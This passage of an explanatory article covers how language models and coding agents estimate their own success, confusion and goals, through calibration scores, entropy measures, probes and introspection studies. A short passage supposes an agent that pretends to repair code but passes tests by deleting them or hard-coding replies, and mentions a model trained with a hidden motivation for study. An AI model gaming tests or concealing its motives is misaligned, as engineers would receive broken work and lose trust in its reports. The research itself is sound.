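# How AI Systems Evaluate Their Own Confusion, Plans and Goals, and Whether Those Evaluations Are Accurate

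## What does it mean for an AI system to evaluate itself?

AI systems can produce estimates about themselves as well as about the world. A chatbot that answers a history question can estimate the percentage chance that its answer is right. A program that repairs software can predict whether a repair will work before starting it, and many systems will describe their own goals if a user asks. Psychologists call the human version of this metacognition, and they studied it for decades before it became a practical question about machines. The question is now practical because people use a system's estimates about itself to decide which answers to check, which jobs to hand over and when to step in.

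The idea is older than current AI. At a 2004 workshop held by DARPA, the research agency of the US military, computer scientists discussed programs that could reason about what they can and cannot do. Amir, Anderson and Chaudhri's *Report on DARPA Workshop on Self-Aware Computer Systems* counts monitoring a battery level as a simple form of self-awareness that computers already had. Most research today concerns language models and the programs built on them.

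### Language models and agents

A language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and computes a probability for each token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. In an example from Jurafsky and Martin's *Speech and Language Processing* (2026), a model given "So long and thanks for" might assign a probability of .44 to "all", .33 to "the", .15 to "your" and .08 to "that". To generate text, the software picks one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the end and runs the model again. If it picks "all", the model might then assign .77 to "the".

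A token probability therefore measures how likely a piece of text is to come next. It can also indicate confidence in an answer, as when a model is asked who wrote *The Origin of Species* and assigns most of the probability to "Charles". But a model may also split its probability between "Charles", "Darwin" and "The", which can all begin the same correct answer. Each probability is then low because the answer can be worded in several ways, even though the model has no doubt about who wrote the book.

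A neural network turns input tokens into an output token by computing long lists of numbers called activations. *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, compares activations to neural activity in a brain. Researchers can read activations with a probe, a small classifier trained on the activations of another model. To test whether activations indicate that an answer is likely to be correct, a researcher would collect many answers, label each one right or wrong, record the activations that accompanied it, and train the probe to predict the label. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) lists two difficulties with this method. It needs carefully chosen data for a well-defined concept, and it finds correlations, so a property that a probe can read may not affect what the model does next. *Understanding AI from the Inside*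 (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) also urges caution about what to conclude from the mere presence of information in a network.

An agent is a language model that uses tools in a loop. *How to Speculate about Uncertainty in Agentic Coding?* (Grotov and Malykh, 2026) describes a coding agent as alternating between reasoning and action. The model writes free text about what to do, then a structured call that names a function and its inputs, such as a command to open a file or run a test. The surrounding software executes the call and appends the result to the text, and the model continues from there.

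### Confusion, plans and goals

*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) opens with an engineer who wants an AI agent to fix an error in an authentication service, which checks who is logging in. Before work begins, an agent that can only read the code estimates a 72% chance of success. Partway through, an agent monitoring progress estimates 78%. When the patch is complete, a reviewing agent estimates 92% and another reviewer told to look for problems still estimates 85%, but the patch fails.

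In their experiments the estimating agents and the agent doing the repair share one underlying model, although the prompts and the available information differ. "Self-evaluation" thus covers a model's estimate of what another run of the same model will achieve. Kaddour and colleagues write the quantity as

$$P(\text{IS}) = P(\text{agent}_M \text{ succeeds on } t \mid \mathcal{I}),$$

the "probability that I succeed", where $M$ is the model, $t$ the task and $\mathcal{I}$ whatever information is available at the time.

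Besides its success, such an agent might estimate how confused it is, meaning how far its understanding of the fault is from the actual fault, or whether it understands the fault well enough to act. Suppose the agent attributes the login error to a missing method in the code. Whether it is right depends on the actual cause of the error. As it works, the agent can observe surprise, such as when a test returns a different error message from the one it expected from its diagnosis. Amir and colleagues describe systems built around this signal, which watch for deviations from expectation, assess the type of anomaly, start a repair strategy and continue watching. Measuring confusion is a separate problem from detecting surprise, because a wrong diagnosis may meet no contrary evidence for a long time, and a faulty network connection may produce an unexpected message even when the diagnosis is correct.

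An agent's evaluation of its plan is accurate if it matches what happens when the agent carries out the plan, but someone has to specify which outcome counts. Kaddour and colleagues ask whether the finished patch resolves the whole task, while Grotov and Malykh ask the narrower question of whether the next piece of code will run without raising an error. Code can run without error and contribute nothing to the repair, so a correct estimate that it will run may be of little help to an engineer in predicting whether the patch will resolve the task.

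Goals are harder to determine. Suppose an agent reports that its goal is to repair the login service, but its behaviour may instead tend towards making the tests pass by whatever means. On most faults, both goals lead to the same patch. They lead to different ones when the agent could also pass by deleting a test or hard-coding the reply that the test looks for, so its conduct in those cases would support or refute the report. Researchers can also train a known motivation into a model. Anthropic trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to have one hidden motivation behind dozens of odd habits, including putting chocolate into every recipe and asking for tips. Because the company knew what it had implanted, it could mark any account of the model's motivation as right or wrong. Researchers have no known motivation to check such accounts against in an ordinary model.

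### Monitoring and control

Forming an estimate and acting on it are separate processes. *Metamemory*, by the psychologists Nelson and Narens (1990), divides a thinking system into an object level, which does the work, and a meta level, which holds a model of that work. Monitoring is the flow of information up to the meta level, and control is the flow of instructions down to the object level. Control brings in no information, so a system also needs monitoring to steer itself. In the running example, the 72% estimate is monitoring, and going ahead, calling in an engineer or starting again would be control.

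A fault in either process can spoil the result. In one experiment that Nelson and Narens recount, college students were told to aim for 100% recall and studied each item on a list until they were sure they would remember it. They recalled 49% on the test. Their rule for when to stop studying was sensible, but they misjudged how well they had learned the material. Nelson and Narens suggest that a person may judge an item by whether it is in short-term memory, which predicts recall a moment later but is a poor guide to recall on an exam. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Metacognition*, people reasoning in a hurry can similarly be misled when they take the fluency of their responses as a sign that the responses are correct.

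Grotov and Malykh's method gives each step of a coding agent a failure score, and a gate blocks the steps that look likely to fail and prompts the agent to plan again. The score was informative about which steps would fail, but using it this way saved computation without solving more tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software repair tasks, the gate cut the share of actions that ended in an error from 21% to 15%, but the share of tasks solved also fell, from 49% to 44%. A new plan does not always lead to a solution, and the gate also blocked some code that would have worked.

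Nelson and Narens also propose that research on monitoring treat people's reports about their own minds as readings from an imperfect instrument. They compare this to the way a student of optics examines a telescope to learn what it shows accurately and what it distorts, whereas early astronomers trusted it to show what was there. The same approach suits a language model's reports about itself.

### Coherence and accuracy

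An estimate is coherent if it fits the system's other beliefs, and accurate if it fits the facts. Suppose the repair agent gives a 60% chance that its patch will pass every test, and a 70% chance that the patch will pass every test and also leave the rest of the service working. These estimates are incoherent, because two outcomes together can't be more likely than either one of them. Anyone, including the agent, could find this error without running any tests. If the agent changed the estimates to 92% and 90%, they would be coherent, but they could still be inaccurate, because the patch may be just as broken as before.

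In the authentication case, the diagnosis matched the error message, the patch matched the diagnosis, and the high estimate matched both. But the estimate depended on the diagnosis and the patch, and nobody had yet tested either against the requirements.

*The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (Dawid, 1982) shows that a forecaster can be coherent and still have a poorly calibrated record. A forecaster is coherent if no combination of bets that the forecaster regards as fair is certain to lose money, which forces the forecaster's probabilities to obey the ordinary laws of probability. Suppose that each day a coherent forecaster names a temperature that the forecaster considers tomorrow's maximum as likely as not to exceed, and that over a long period the maximum exceeds it on 80% of days. An onlooker would conclude that the forecasts run too low, but the forecaster would not. Each forecast already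 took account of every earlier miss, and each time the forecaster put the chance at exactly one half. By the forecaster's own probabilities, the record is as unlikely as a fair coin landing heads on 80% of a long series of tosses, and it gives no reason to think the next figure is off. Dawid proved that any coherent forecaster who learns each outcome before making the next forecast must be certain of being well calibrated in the long run. Good and bad forecasters alike hold this certainty, so it is not evidence of accuracy.

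### Scoring estimates against outcomes

One failed patch does not refute an estimate of 92%, since patches with a 92% chance of working fail about one time in twelve. Testing the accuracy of such estimates requires comparing many of them with their outcomes.

Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and frequencies: of the repairs that an agent rates at 80%, about 80% should succeed. The usual summary is the expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort the estimates into groups by confidence, commonly ten groups of equal width, as in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026). In each group they take the gap between the average confidence and the share of successes, and then they average the gaps:

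$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\lvert \text{confidence}_b - \text{success rate}_b \rvert,$$

where $n_b$ of the $n$ estimates fall in group $b$. Zero is perfect.

Discrimination is the degree to which successes receive higher confidence than failures, whatever the average level of confidence. The standard measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, explain it with brain scans. One reader rated 51 abnormal and 58 normal scans on a five-point scale of suspicion. Pairing every abnormal scan with every normal one gives 2,958 pairs. A pair scores 1 if the abnormal scan got the higher rating, one half for a tie and 0 otherwise. The average score, 0.893, is the AUROC. For an agent, successful tasks take the place of abnormal scans and confidence takes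 the place of suspicion. The AUROC depends only on the order of the confidence estimates, so halving them all would leave it unchanged.

The Brier score mixes both properties. It is the average squared difference between the estimate and the outcome, with success as 1 and failure as 0, so an estimate of 80% costs 0.04 if the repair works and 0.64 if it fails. Lower is better. The meteorologist Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, wanted a score that forecasters could not improve by stating something other than their real opinion. If a forecaster believes the chance is $q$ and states $f$, the score to expect is

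$$q(1-f)^2 + (1-q)f^2 = (f-q)^2 + q(1-q),$$

which is lowest when $f = q$. (Brier added up the errors for rain and for no rain, so the original scale runs from 0 to 2, double the one in use here.)

Suppose an agent attempts twenty repair tasks and solves seven, or 35%. Kaddour and colleagues found the same success rate for GPT-5.2-Codex, an OpenAI coding model, on 100 difficult tasks. The table shows scores for four ways the agent might assign estimates to the twenty tasks.

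| Estimates | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35% on every task | 0 | 0.228 | 0.5 |
| 73% on every task | 0.38 | 0.372 | 0.5 |
| 90% on the seven successes, 70% on the thirteen failures | 0.49 | 0.322 | 1 |
| 80% on five tasks (four succeed), 20% on fifteen (three succeed) | 0 | 0.160 | 0.75 |

The agent that always gives 35% is perfectly calibrated, because all its estimates fall in one group, where the average confidence and the success rate are both 35%. But the two tasks in each of the 91 pairs of a success and a failure get the same estimate, so its AUROC is 0.5, the same as guessing. Its estimates can't help an engineer pick out the thirteen tasks to do by hand. Dawid makes the same point about a weather forecaster who gives the long-run frequency of rain every day.

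This happens with real data too. Grotov and Malykh compared their trained failure predictor with one that always gave the overall success rate. The constant predictor had a better ECE (0.008 against 0.024) but a worse Brier score (0.129 against 0.101). In *Calibeating*, Foster and Hart argue that calibration is a poor test of expertise because a forecaster can always make the calibration error arbitrarily small. They recommend the Brier score, which is the sum of calibration error and what they call refinement, meaning how much outcomes vary among cases given the same forecast. The constant 35% forecast's score of 0.228 is all refinement, while the score of 0.322 for the agent that gives 90% and 70% is all calibration error, because the cases to which it gave the same forecast all had the same outcome.

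Anyone with a record of that agent's past results can easily correct its estimates by reading 90% as "will succeed" and 70% as "will fail". Relabelling a constant 73% can only turn it into a constant 35%, which still doesn't show which tasks will succeed. How much calibration matters also depends on how the estimates are used. A gate that blocks the lowest-ranked actions works as long as the order is right. A rule such as "go ahead if the chance is above one half" depends on the number itself, so the 90%-and-70% agent would attempt all twenty tasks.

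The overconfidence in the second row of the table is realistic. After reviewing finished patches, GPT-5.2-Codex gave an average estimate of 73%, and *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) found that every model it tested on multi-step software tasks was overconfident. Discrimination is harder to establish with samples as small as the 100 tasks Kaddour and colleagues used. When they asked GPT-5.2-Codex for estimates before the work began, its AUROC was 0.62, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.50 (pure guessing) to 0.75 (a moderately useful ranking).

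## How can a system measure its own confusion?

The scores in the previous section compare estimates with outcomes, so nobody can compute them until the outcomes are known. An agent halfway through a repair needs a number it can compute while it works. Researchers have proposed several, and most measure how spread out a model's predictions or answers are. Spread is an imperfect guide to confusion, because a system can be unsure about something it understands well or confident in a mistake.

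### Entropy of the next token

The cheapest measure is the entropy of the probabilities that a language model assigns to the next token. If a token has probability $p$, the surprise on seeing it is $-\log_2 p$ bits. That comes to 1 bit for a token with a probability of one half, 2 bits for one quarter and nothing for a certainty. Entropy is the average surprise that the model expects:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i.$$

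In the earlier example, four continuations of "So long and thanks for" had probabilities of .44, .33, .15 and .08, which gives an entropy of 1.75 bits. An even split among the four would give 2 bits. The software already calculates these probabilities to pick a token, so computing the entropy takes almost no extra compute.

*Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) points out that token entropy mixes doubt about what to say with doubt about how to phrase it, as in the earlier example of "Charles" and "Darwin". Longer answers also tend to look more uncertain, because the probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities. Researchers often correct for this by averaging over tokens, but *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) notes that the correction assumes uncertainty doesn't depend on length, and sometimes it does.

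### Disagreement among sampled answers

Another approach is to ask the model the same question several times and see whether the answers agree. On a multiple-choice question there is no need to repeat anything, because the probabilities of the options show how often each would come up. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, define output consistency on a question with $M$ options as

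$$\text{consistency} = 1 - \frac{H}{\log_2 M},$$

which is 0 if the model favours no option and 1 if it always picks the same one. A model that gives 97% to one of four options and 1% to each of the others scores 0.88, whether or not the favoured option is right.

Free-text answers are harder to compare because the same answer can take many forms. Kuhn and colleagues introduced semantic entropy to deal with this. The procedure first samples a set of answers, then sorts them into groups with the same meaning, and finally computes the entropy over the groups:

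$$\text{SE} = -\sum_c p(c)\log_2 p(c), \qquad p(c) = \sum_{s \in c} p(s),$$

where $p(s)$ is the probability of an answer $s$ and $c$ is a group of answers. Suppose a model asked for the capital of France gives "Paris" a probability of 0.5, "It's Paris" 0.4 and "London" 0.1. The entropy over the three strings is 1.36 bits. Once the first two are in one group with a probability of 0.9, the entropy falls to 0.47 bits.

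Two answers belong in the same group if each implies the other, given the question. Kuhn and colleagues used a smaller language model to judge this, and it was right on 93% to 96% of the 300 answers they labelled by hand, depending on the dataset. Grouping $M$ samples can require up to $M(M-1)/2$ comparisons, but these take little compute compared with generating the answers, and fewer than 20 samples are often enough. A variant that *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* (2026) calls cluster-assignment entropy counts the answers in each group, so it works without access to the model's probabilities.

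Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, tested semantic entropy on 30 combinations of models and question sets, with ten samples per question. It predicted which answers were wrong with an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy over the exact wording. The method is designed to detect what they call confabulations, which are answers that are both wrong and arbitrary. For example, when they repeatedly asked a model the same question about the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, it sometimes named the right protein variant and sometimes a different one.

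Semantic entropy can't detect a mistake that a model makes every time, such as a common misconception learned from its training data. If all ten answers contain the same mistake, the entropy is zero. Errors in the grouping step can also cause false alarms. Asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, a model answered "1998" in one sample and "1 October 1998" in others. The method put these compatible answers in different groups and flagged a confabulation.

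### Disagreement among models

Sampling from one model shows how much its own answers vary, but not whether a model with different training would have given the same ones. To find that out, researchers can train several models separately and compare their predictions. They measure the disagreement as the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the individual predictions:

$$\text{disagreement} = H\!\left(\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k} q_k\right) - \frac{1}{K}\sum_k H(q_k),$$

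where $q_k$ is the prediction of model $k$ out of $K$. Suppose two models predict whether a test will pass. If both give 50%, the average prediction has an entropy of 1 bit and so does each model, which leaves a disagreement of zero. If one gives 90% and the other 10%, the average is still 50%, but each model alone has an entropy of only 0.47 bits, so the disagreement is 0.53 bits. In the second case the models have learned different things, and more data could settle which of them is right.

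Training several large models is often too expensive, as Kuhn and colleagues note. *The Anatomy of Uncertainty in LLMs* (2026) describes a cheaper method, which makes several copies of one model and trains a small set of added weights for each. The copies share almost everything the original model learned, including its errors. Even models trained from scratch will produce the same falsehood if it appears throughout their shared training data.

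### Verbal confidence and probes

Researchers can also ask a model how sure it is. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, showed each model a question, the options and the answer it had already picked, then asked it to choose one of ten confidence levels from "No chance" to "Almost certain". Yax and colleagues asked for a number before the model answered, so that it would have to judge whether it knew the answer rather than inspect one it had already given.

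Asking a model how confident it is requires only one short extra output and no access to its probabilities. But the model generates its stated confidence as text, like anything else it writes, and the statement may have little to do with how it arrived at the answer. Before any training on the task, verbal confidence in Yax and colleagues' ten models had a correlation of 0.04 with accuracy.

A probe bypasses the model's words and reads its activations. In Yax and colleagues' version,

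$$\text{confidence} = \sigma(\mathbf{v} \cdot \mathbf{t}),$$

where $\mathbf{t}$ is the list of activations after the model has read the question, $\mathbf{v}$ is a list of weights that the probe learns from examples, and $\sigma$ is a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. They trained the probe together with some added weights in the model, and the correlation with accuracy on unfamiliar topics reached 0.73. (A later section takes up what such a trained signal follows.)

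A trained probe needs only one pass through the model. Most of the work is in collecting labelled answers to train it, and it may fail on questions unlike those in its training set. Farquhar and colleagues found that a classifier of this type performed worse when they trained it on one set of questions and tested it on another. *Semantic Entropy Probes* trains probes to predict semantic entropy instead, which requires no answer key. These probes take much less computation than measuring semantic entropy directly, but they too will miss errors that the model makes consistently.

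### Excess surprise

None of these measures uses anything that happens after the prediction. An agent, though, receives results all the time, and it can compare them with what it expected. Surprise alone is a poor measure of confusion, because some things are unpredictable however well one understands them. A better candidate is excess surprise, which is the average surprise that a model meets minus the entropy that it predicted:

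$$\text{excess} = -\sum_y p(y)\log_2 q(y) \;-\; H(q),$$

where $q(y)$ is the probability that the model gives to an outcome $y$ and $p(y)$ is how often the outcome occurs.

Suppose a repair agent gives each test a 90% chance of passing, but only half of them pass. Each pass carries 0.15 bits of surprise and each failure carries 3.32, for an average of 1.74 bits. If the agent's probabilities were right, the average would be 0.47 bits, so the excess is 1.27 bits per test. Now suppose a model gives a fair coin a 50% chance of landing heads. The expected and actual surprise are both 1 bit per toss. The excess is zero because the model isn't confused about the coin, even though no two-outcome event is less predictable.

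As with the failed patch, a single result is weak evidence. But if five of the first ten tests fail, the agent should doubt its 90% estimates, because if they were correct, five or more failures would happen in only about one in 600 such runs.

Excess surprise also has a blind spot. For two outcomes, the formula simplifies to

$$\text{excess} = (q - p)\log_2\frac{q}{1-q},$$

where $q$ is the probability that the model gives to one outcome and $p$ is how often that outcome occurs. This is zero when $q$ equals $p$, as it should be. But it is also zero when $q$ is one half, whatever $p$ is. Suppose an agent gives every test a 50% chance, and 90% of them pass. It meets exactly 1 bit of surprise each time, just as it expected, although a better model would meet only 0.47. The agent is ignorant of something it could easily learn, and its surprises give no sign of it.

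A simple tally of passes and failures would expose the problem in this case, but it wouldn't reveal any fault in an agent that always gave the overall success rate, like the one that gave 35% on every task.

*Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models* (2019) found that the entropy of text generated by models such as GPT-2 rises as the text gets longer. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (Cao, Valiant and Liang, 2025) made a related comparison for language models as a whole, between the entropy of the text they generated and their average surprise on text by people. In base models, which have not been trained as assistants, entropy was higher than surprise, and the gap grew with the length of the text. The paper's explanation is that when a model happens to generate an odd token, that token becomes part of its input and makes the input less familiar. Training models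 to follow instructions reduced the entropy but made human text more surprising to them, and the largest models ended up with too little entropy, which means they underestimate how surprising real text will be.

Subtracting the expected surprise also helps to separate unexpected events from unlikely ones. Faraji, Preuschoff and Gerstner (2016), in *Balancing New Against Old Information*, give the example of parking next to a green BMW with a 5 on its number plate. The chance of parking next to that car is tiny, but nobody is surprised, because nobody expected a different one. They argue that surprise should depend on how committed someone was to a belief. In an example adapted from theirs, two colleagues predict which of four candidates will become chief executive. One gives the first candidate a 75% chance and the second 25%, while the other gives all four the same chance. If the second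 candidate gets the job, the surprise is 2 bits for both colleagues. The first colleague expected 0.81 bits, so the excess is 1.19 bits, while the second expected 2 bits and has no excess.

Faraji and colleagues' formula measures surprise by comparing a person's beliefs with what the event alone would suggest. *A taxonomy of surprise definitions* (2022) shows that it differs from two older measures, one based on how improbable the event was and the other on how much it changed the person's beliefs.

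### The noisy TV problem

Agents that learn by exploring show what goes wrong when designers treat all surprise as a sign of something to learn. Many such agents receive a reward for reaching situations that they predict badly. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, used the reward

$$r_t = -\log p(x_{t+1} \mid x_t, a_t),$$

which is the surprise at the next observation $x_{t+1}$, given the current observation $x_t$ and the action $a_t$. With no other reward, their agents learned to play many video games quite well. But if the next observation is random, even a perfect predictor earns an average reward equal to its entropy, and the agent will seek out randomness for its own sake. Burda and colleagues tested this by putting a television in a maze and letting the agent change the channel at random. The agent learned to find its goal far more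 slowly, though it sometimes got there in the end.

According to *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021), researchers noticed the problem soon after the first curious agents appeared in the early 1990s, and the first remedy was to reward only errors that shrink with practice. In *Curiosity-Critic*, Bhaskara and Wang (2026) extend a similar idea by training a second network, the critic, to estimate how much error will remain once the agent has learned all it can about a situation. The reward is the current error minus that estimate.

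They tested this on a grid of 900 cells. Each cell in one half always showed the same pattern of 200 pixels, and each cell in the other half showed a new random pattern on every visit. After 35,000 steps, they measured each agent's average prediction error in the learnable half. The agent rewarded for raw error had an error of 7.11, because it spent nearly all its time among the random cells. An agent that moved at random had an error of 2.35, and the agent with the critic had 1.86. The critic needed only about 400 steps to get close to the right value for the random cells, since it is easier to learn that something is unpredictable than to learn a pattern.

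The grid is a simple world, and the method also has a more general limitation, because the critic estimates the error that this particular agent will be left with, and part of that error may come from the agent's own shortcomings. If a pattern is real but too complex for the agent's network, the critic will treat it as noise. Burda and colleagues similarly point out that a fully deterministic world can look random to an agent that sees only part of it.

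### Kinds of uncertainty

A measure of confusion is more useful if it shows what to do next. The repair agent may be uncertain for at least four reasons, and each calls for a different response.

| Source of uncertainty | Example | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous request | The engineer asks for a longer login timeout, and the service has two timeouts | Ask |
| Missing knowledge | The agent doesn't know which inputs a library function takes | Look it up |
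| Irreducible chance | One connection in fifty to an outside server fails at random | Proceed, if the odds are good enough |
| Wrong model of the situation | The agent blames a missing method, but a security certificate has expired | Rethink |

Statisticians traditionally distinguish epistemic uncertainty, which more knowledge could reduce, from aleatoric uncertainty, which it could not. Uncertainty about an ambiguous request fits neither category well, because a better model still couldn't determine which timeout the engineer meant, but the engineer could clarify it in a few words.

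Vashurin, Seleznyov and colleagues (2026), in *Specification-Aware Predictive Uncertainty Decomposition*, therefore divide uncertainty into three parts. Suppose a model is asked "Who won the race?" and gives two runners a 50% chance each, so the entropy is 1 bit. The user might have had either of two races in mind, and the model might know both winners. Then a clarification would remove the whole bit. Or it might be clear which race the user meant, while half of a group of separately trained models name one winner and half name the other. Then the bit comes from missing knowledge. If the question were about tomorrow's race between two equally good runners, the bit would be chance and nothing would remove it. In general,

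$$H(q) = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[H(q_{z,\theta})\big]}_{\text{chance}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}(q_{z,\theta}\,\|\,q_\theta)\big]}_{\text{ambiguity}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}(q_\theta\,\|\,q)\big]}_{\text{missing knowledge}}.$$

Here $q_{z,\theta}$ is the prediction of model $\theta$ given that the request means $z$, $q_\theta$ is the same model's prediction without that information, and $q$ is the average of $q_\theta$ over all the models. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over models and meanings. To compute the terms, the software has to generate possible clarifications and collect answers to each from several models.

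The extra work helps detect ambiguity. Vashurin and colleagues tested a small Gemma model from Google on 1,971 questions, 1,141 of them ambiguous. Total entropy separated ambiguous questions from clear ones with an AUROC of 0.52, barely better than guessing, while the ambiguity term reached 0.66. On a second set, which compared intact questions with damaged versions of them, total entropy reached 0.74 and the ambiguity term 0.78.

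A single score measures confusion poorly because different sources of confusion bias it in opposite directions. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) tests 16 measures on 539 questions, each in three versions: one with a single right answer, one with several and one too vague to answer. The measures overstate the model's uncertainty when a question has several right answers. For example, a model asked to name a desert animal might give eight animals equal probability, which produces 3 bits of entropy even though any of the eight would be correct. The measures understate uncertainty when a question is vague. The models almost never asked for clarification and kept to one interpretation, so their answers agreed with each other.

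The study scores each measure by how well it picks out the answers to discard, with 0 for random choice and 1 for perfect choice. Semantic entropy scored 0.59 on questions with one right answer, 0.43 on those with several, and 0.44 when vague questions were included. Verbal confidence scored higher on questions with one right answer, at 0.61, but lower on the other two sets, at 0.26 and 0.42. The main tests used models from 2024 and 2025, and a smaller test of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6 showed the same pattern.

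Measuring confusion is difficult partly because how ambiguous a question is to a model depends on the model's knowledge. *What Is a Clarification?* (2026) observes that larger models tend to produce more of the valid answers to an ambiguous question. A model that has information about only one race will consistently name that race's winner. Its low entropy then reflects a gap in its knowledge, and nothing prompts it to ask which race the user meant. *The Anatomy of Uncertainty in LLMs* also finds that the categories of uncertainty overlap, since an ambiguous prompt can make a model's sampled answers more random.

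Activations seem to distinguish ambiguity more directly. *U-Space* (2026) uses pairs of nearly identical prompts, one ambiguous and one clear. In one pair, a morning van holds 40 crates and an evening van holds 64. The ambiguous prompt states that "it" was loaded to three quarters of capacity, and the clear prompt replaces "it" with "the morning van". Subtracting the average activations for the clear prompts from those for the ambiguous ones gives a direction in activation space. The tokens most closely associated with that direction included "ambiguous", "uncertain" and their equivalents in other languages. The comparison used only 12 pairs and does not show whether the model uses this information, which the next section discusses.

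None of these breakdowns includes the possibility that the system's model of the situation is wrong. They divide up the uncertainty in a system's predictions, and an agent that is sure of a wrong diagnosis may have no uncertainty to divide. Its answers agree with one another, as do its copies, and its stated confidence is high. To discover the mistake, the agent has to make predictions from the diagnosis and check them against results, as is done when measuring excess surprise.

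### How much confidence is enough

Whether a given level of uncertainty should stop a system depends on what is at stake. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses $c$ points and declining to answer earns nothing. If the chance of being right is $p$, then answering earns $p - (1-p)c$ on average, which is above zero only when

$$p > \frac{c}{1+c}.$$

The threshold is 50% if a mistake does as much harm as a right answer does good, and 90% if it does nine times as much. In the login example from the previous section, a reviewing agent gave the patch a 92% chance of working. That would be enough to go ahead at a ratio of nine to one, but not at twenty to one, where the threshold is about 95%. Kumaran and colleagues make the same point about medicine, where a wrong answer usually does more harm than a refusal.

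This rule works only if $p$ is a calibrated probability. Comparing an entropy of 0.8 bits with a 90% threshold requires knowing how often answers with that entropy are right. Even token probabilities usually need adjusting. Kumaran and colleagues divided the scores used to compute them by a constant, chosen on 1,000 separate questions to make confidence match accuracy as closely as possible.

The kind of uncertainty also matters when the system can ask a question as well as answer or decline. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, a mistake loses 4, and a clarifying question loses 0.2. An agent that knows both timeouts but not which one the engineer meant has a 50% chance of being right, so it would lose 1.5 points on average by guessing. If it asks first, it will be right and earn 0.8. An agent predicting a coin toss also has a 50% chance of being right, but it shouldn't ask, because the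 reply wouldn't improve its prediction and it would lose another 0.2 points.

### The metacognitive loop

The metacognitive loop, which Anderson and Perlis developed at the University of Maryland, is an early design that joins detection to response. Amir and colleagues describe it as a cycle of noting an anomaly, assessing it and guiding a response into place. In the login repair, the agent might expect its patch to change an error message but find the same message as before. It could run the test again in case the failure was random, look up the message, ask the engineer which login page was at fault, or drop the diagnosis. The loop keeps running during the response, so a repair that goes wrong counts as a new anomaly.

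Standard algorithms that learn from rewards recover slowly when the rewards suddenly change. Amir and colleagues report that adding even a minimal version of the loop improved these algorithms' performance significantly. Faraji and colleagues explain why such a signal is useful. In a stable but noisy world, a learner should average over many observations. After a sudden change, the old observations are misleading, so the learner should give more weight to the latest ones. They built a learning rule that switches from the first approach to the second when there is a burst of surprise.

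The loop can only catch violations of expectations the system has, so an agent benefits from choosing tests where it can make a definite prediction from its diagnosis. If it believes that a missing method causes the login error, it can add only that method and predict that this one error will disappear. If the error remains, the agent learns that the diagnosis is wrong or incomplete before building a whole patch on it.

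## Do language models read their own internal states?

Researchers can estimate a model's uncertainty, and how likely its answer is to be correct, from its activations, but this does not show that the model itself uses that information. Several studies report that models do use it to decline questions, catch mistakes or detect that someone has tampered with their activations. Critics reply that simpler processes could produce the same behaviour. The two sides also disagree about how much a model must do to count as reading its own states.

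### Two conditions for introspection

*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) proposes two conditions for introspection: privileged access and second-order computation. Privileged access means that a report depends on internal states in a way that nobody could work out from the input alone. For example, a model's report that it is unsure about a question on medieval tax law is weak evidence of privileged access, because anyone who saw the question might have guessed that the model would be unsure.

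Second-order computation means the report comes from a state that represents something about another internal state, such as the fact that the model produced its answer by guessing. Privileged access does not guarantee this, because everything a language model does depends on its activations. When a model labels a film review as positive, it uses its activations, but the label is about the film. Singh and colleagues also imagine a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the activations exceed a certain size. The rule might detect tampering reliably, but it would not be introspective.

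This standard is demanding. Singh and colleagues acknowledge another view, that people know their own minds largely by inference, as they know other people's. A model could more easily meet a standard based on that view. Singh and colleagues have no direct test for second-order computation, but they suggest looking for a signal that responds to many kinds of disturbance and that the model uses to hedge or change course. Researchers should also be able to separate the signal from its usual trigger. For example, a tampering detector should not respond when the activations are large for some other reason.

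### Confidence and the choice to answer

The most direct evidence that confidence affects behaviour comes from a four-phase experiment by Kumaran and colleagues. They gave models 1,000 factual questions with four options each. In the first phase the models had to answer, and the researchers recorded the models' confidence in their answers. In the second phase the models could also decline. This is a clean test of whether confidence predicts when a model declines, because the researchers measured confidence before the models had that option.

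When OpenAI's GPT-4o had to answer, it got 637 questions right and 363 wrong. When it could decline, it declined 566, got 300 right and got 134 wrong. When its confidence rose by ten percentage points, it became about 12 percentage points less likely to decline, and at 77% confidence it was equally likely to answer or decline. Confidence predicted declining much better than the question's difficulty, its wording or the ease of finding relevant text on Wikipedia did. But confidence alone accounted for about a tenth of the variation in GPT-4o's choices, by a standard measure of fit.

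The third phase tested whether confidence causes the choice. Kumaran and colleagues changed the activations of Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, by a technique that researchers call steering. They first computed a margin $m$ for each question and used it to find a direction $\mathbf{v}$ in the activations:

$$m = \max_{i \le 4} C_i - C_{\text{decline}}, \qquad \mathbf{v} = \overline{\mathbf{r}}_{\text{high } m} - \overline{\mathbf{r}}_{\text{low } m}.$$

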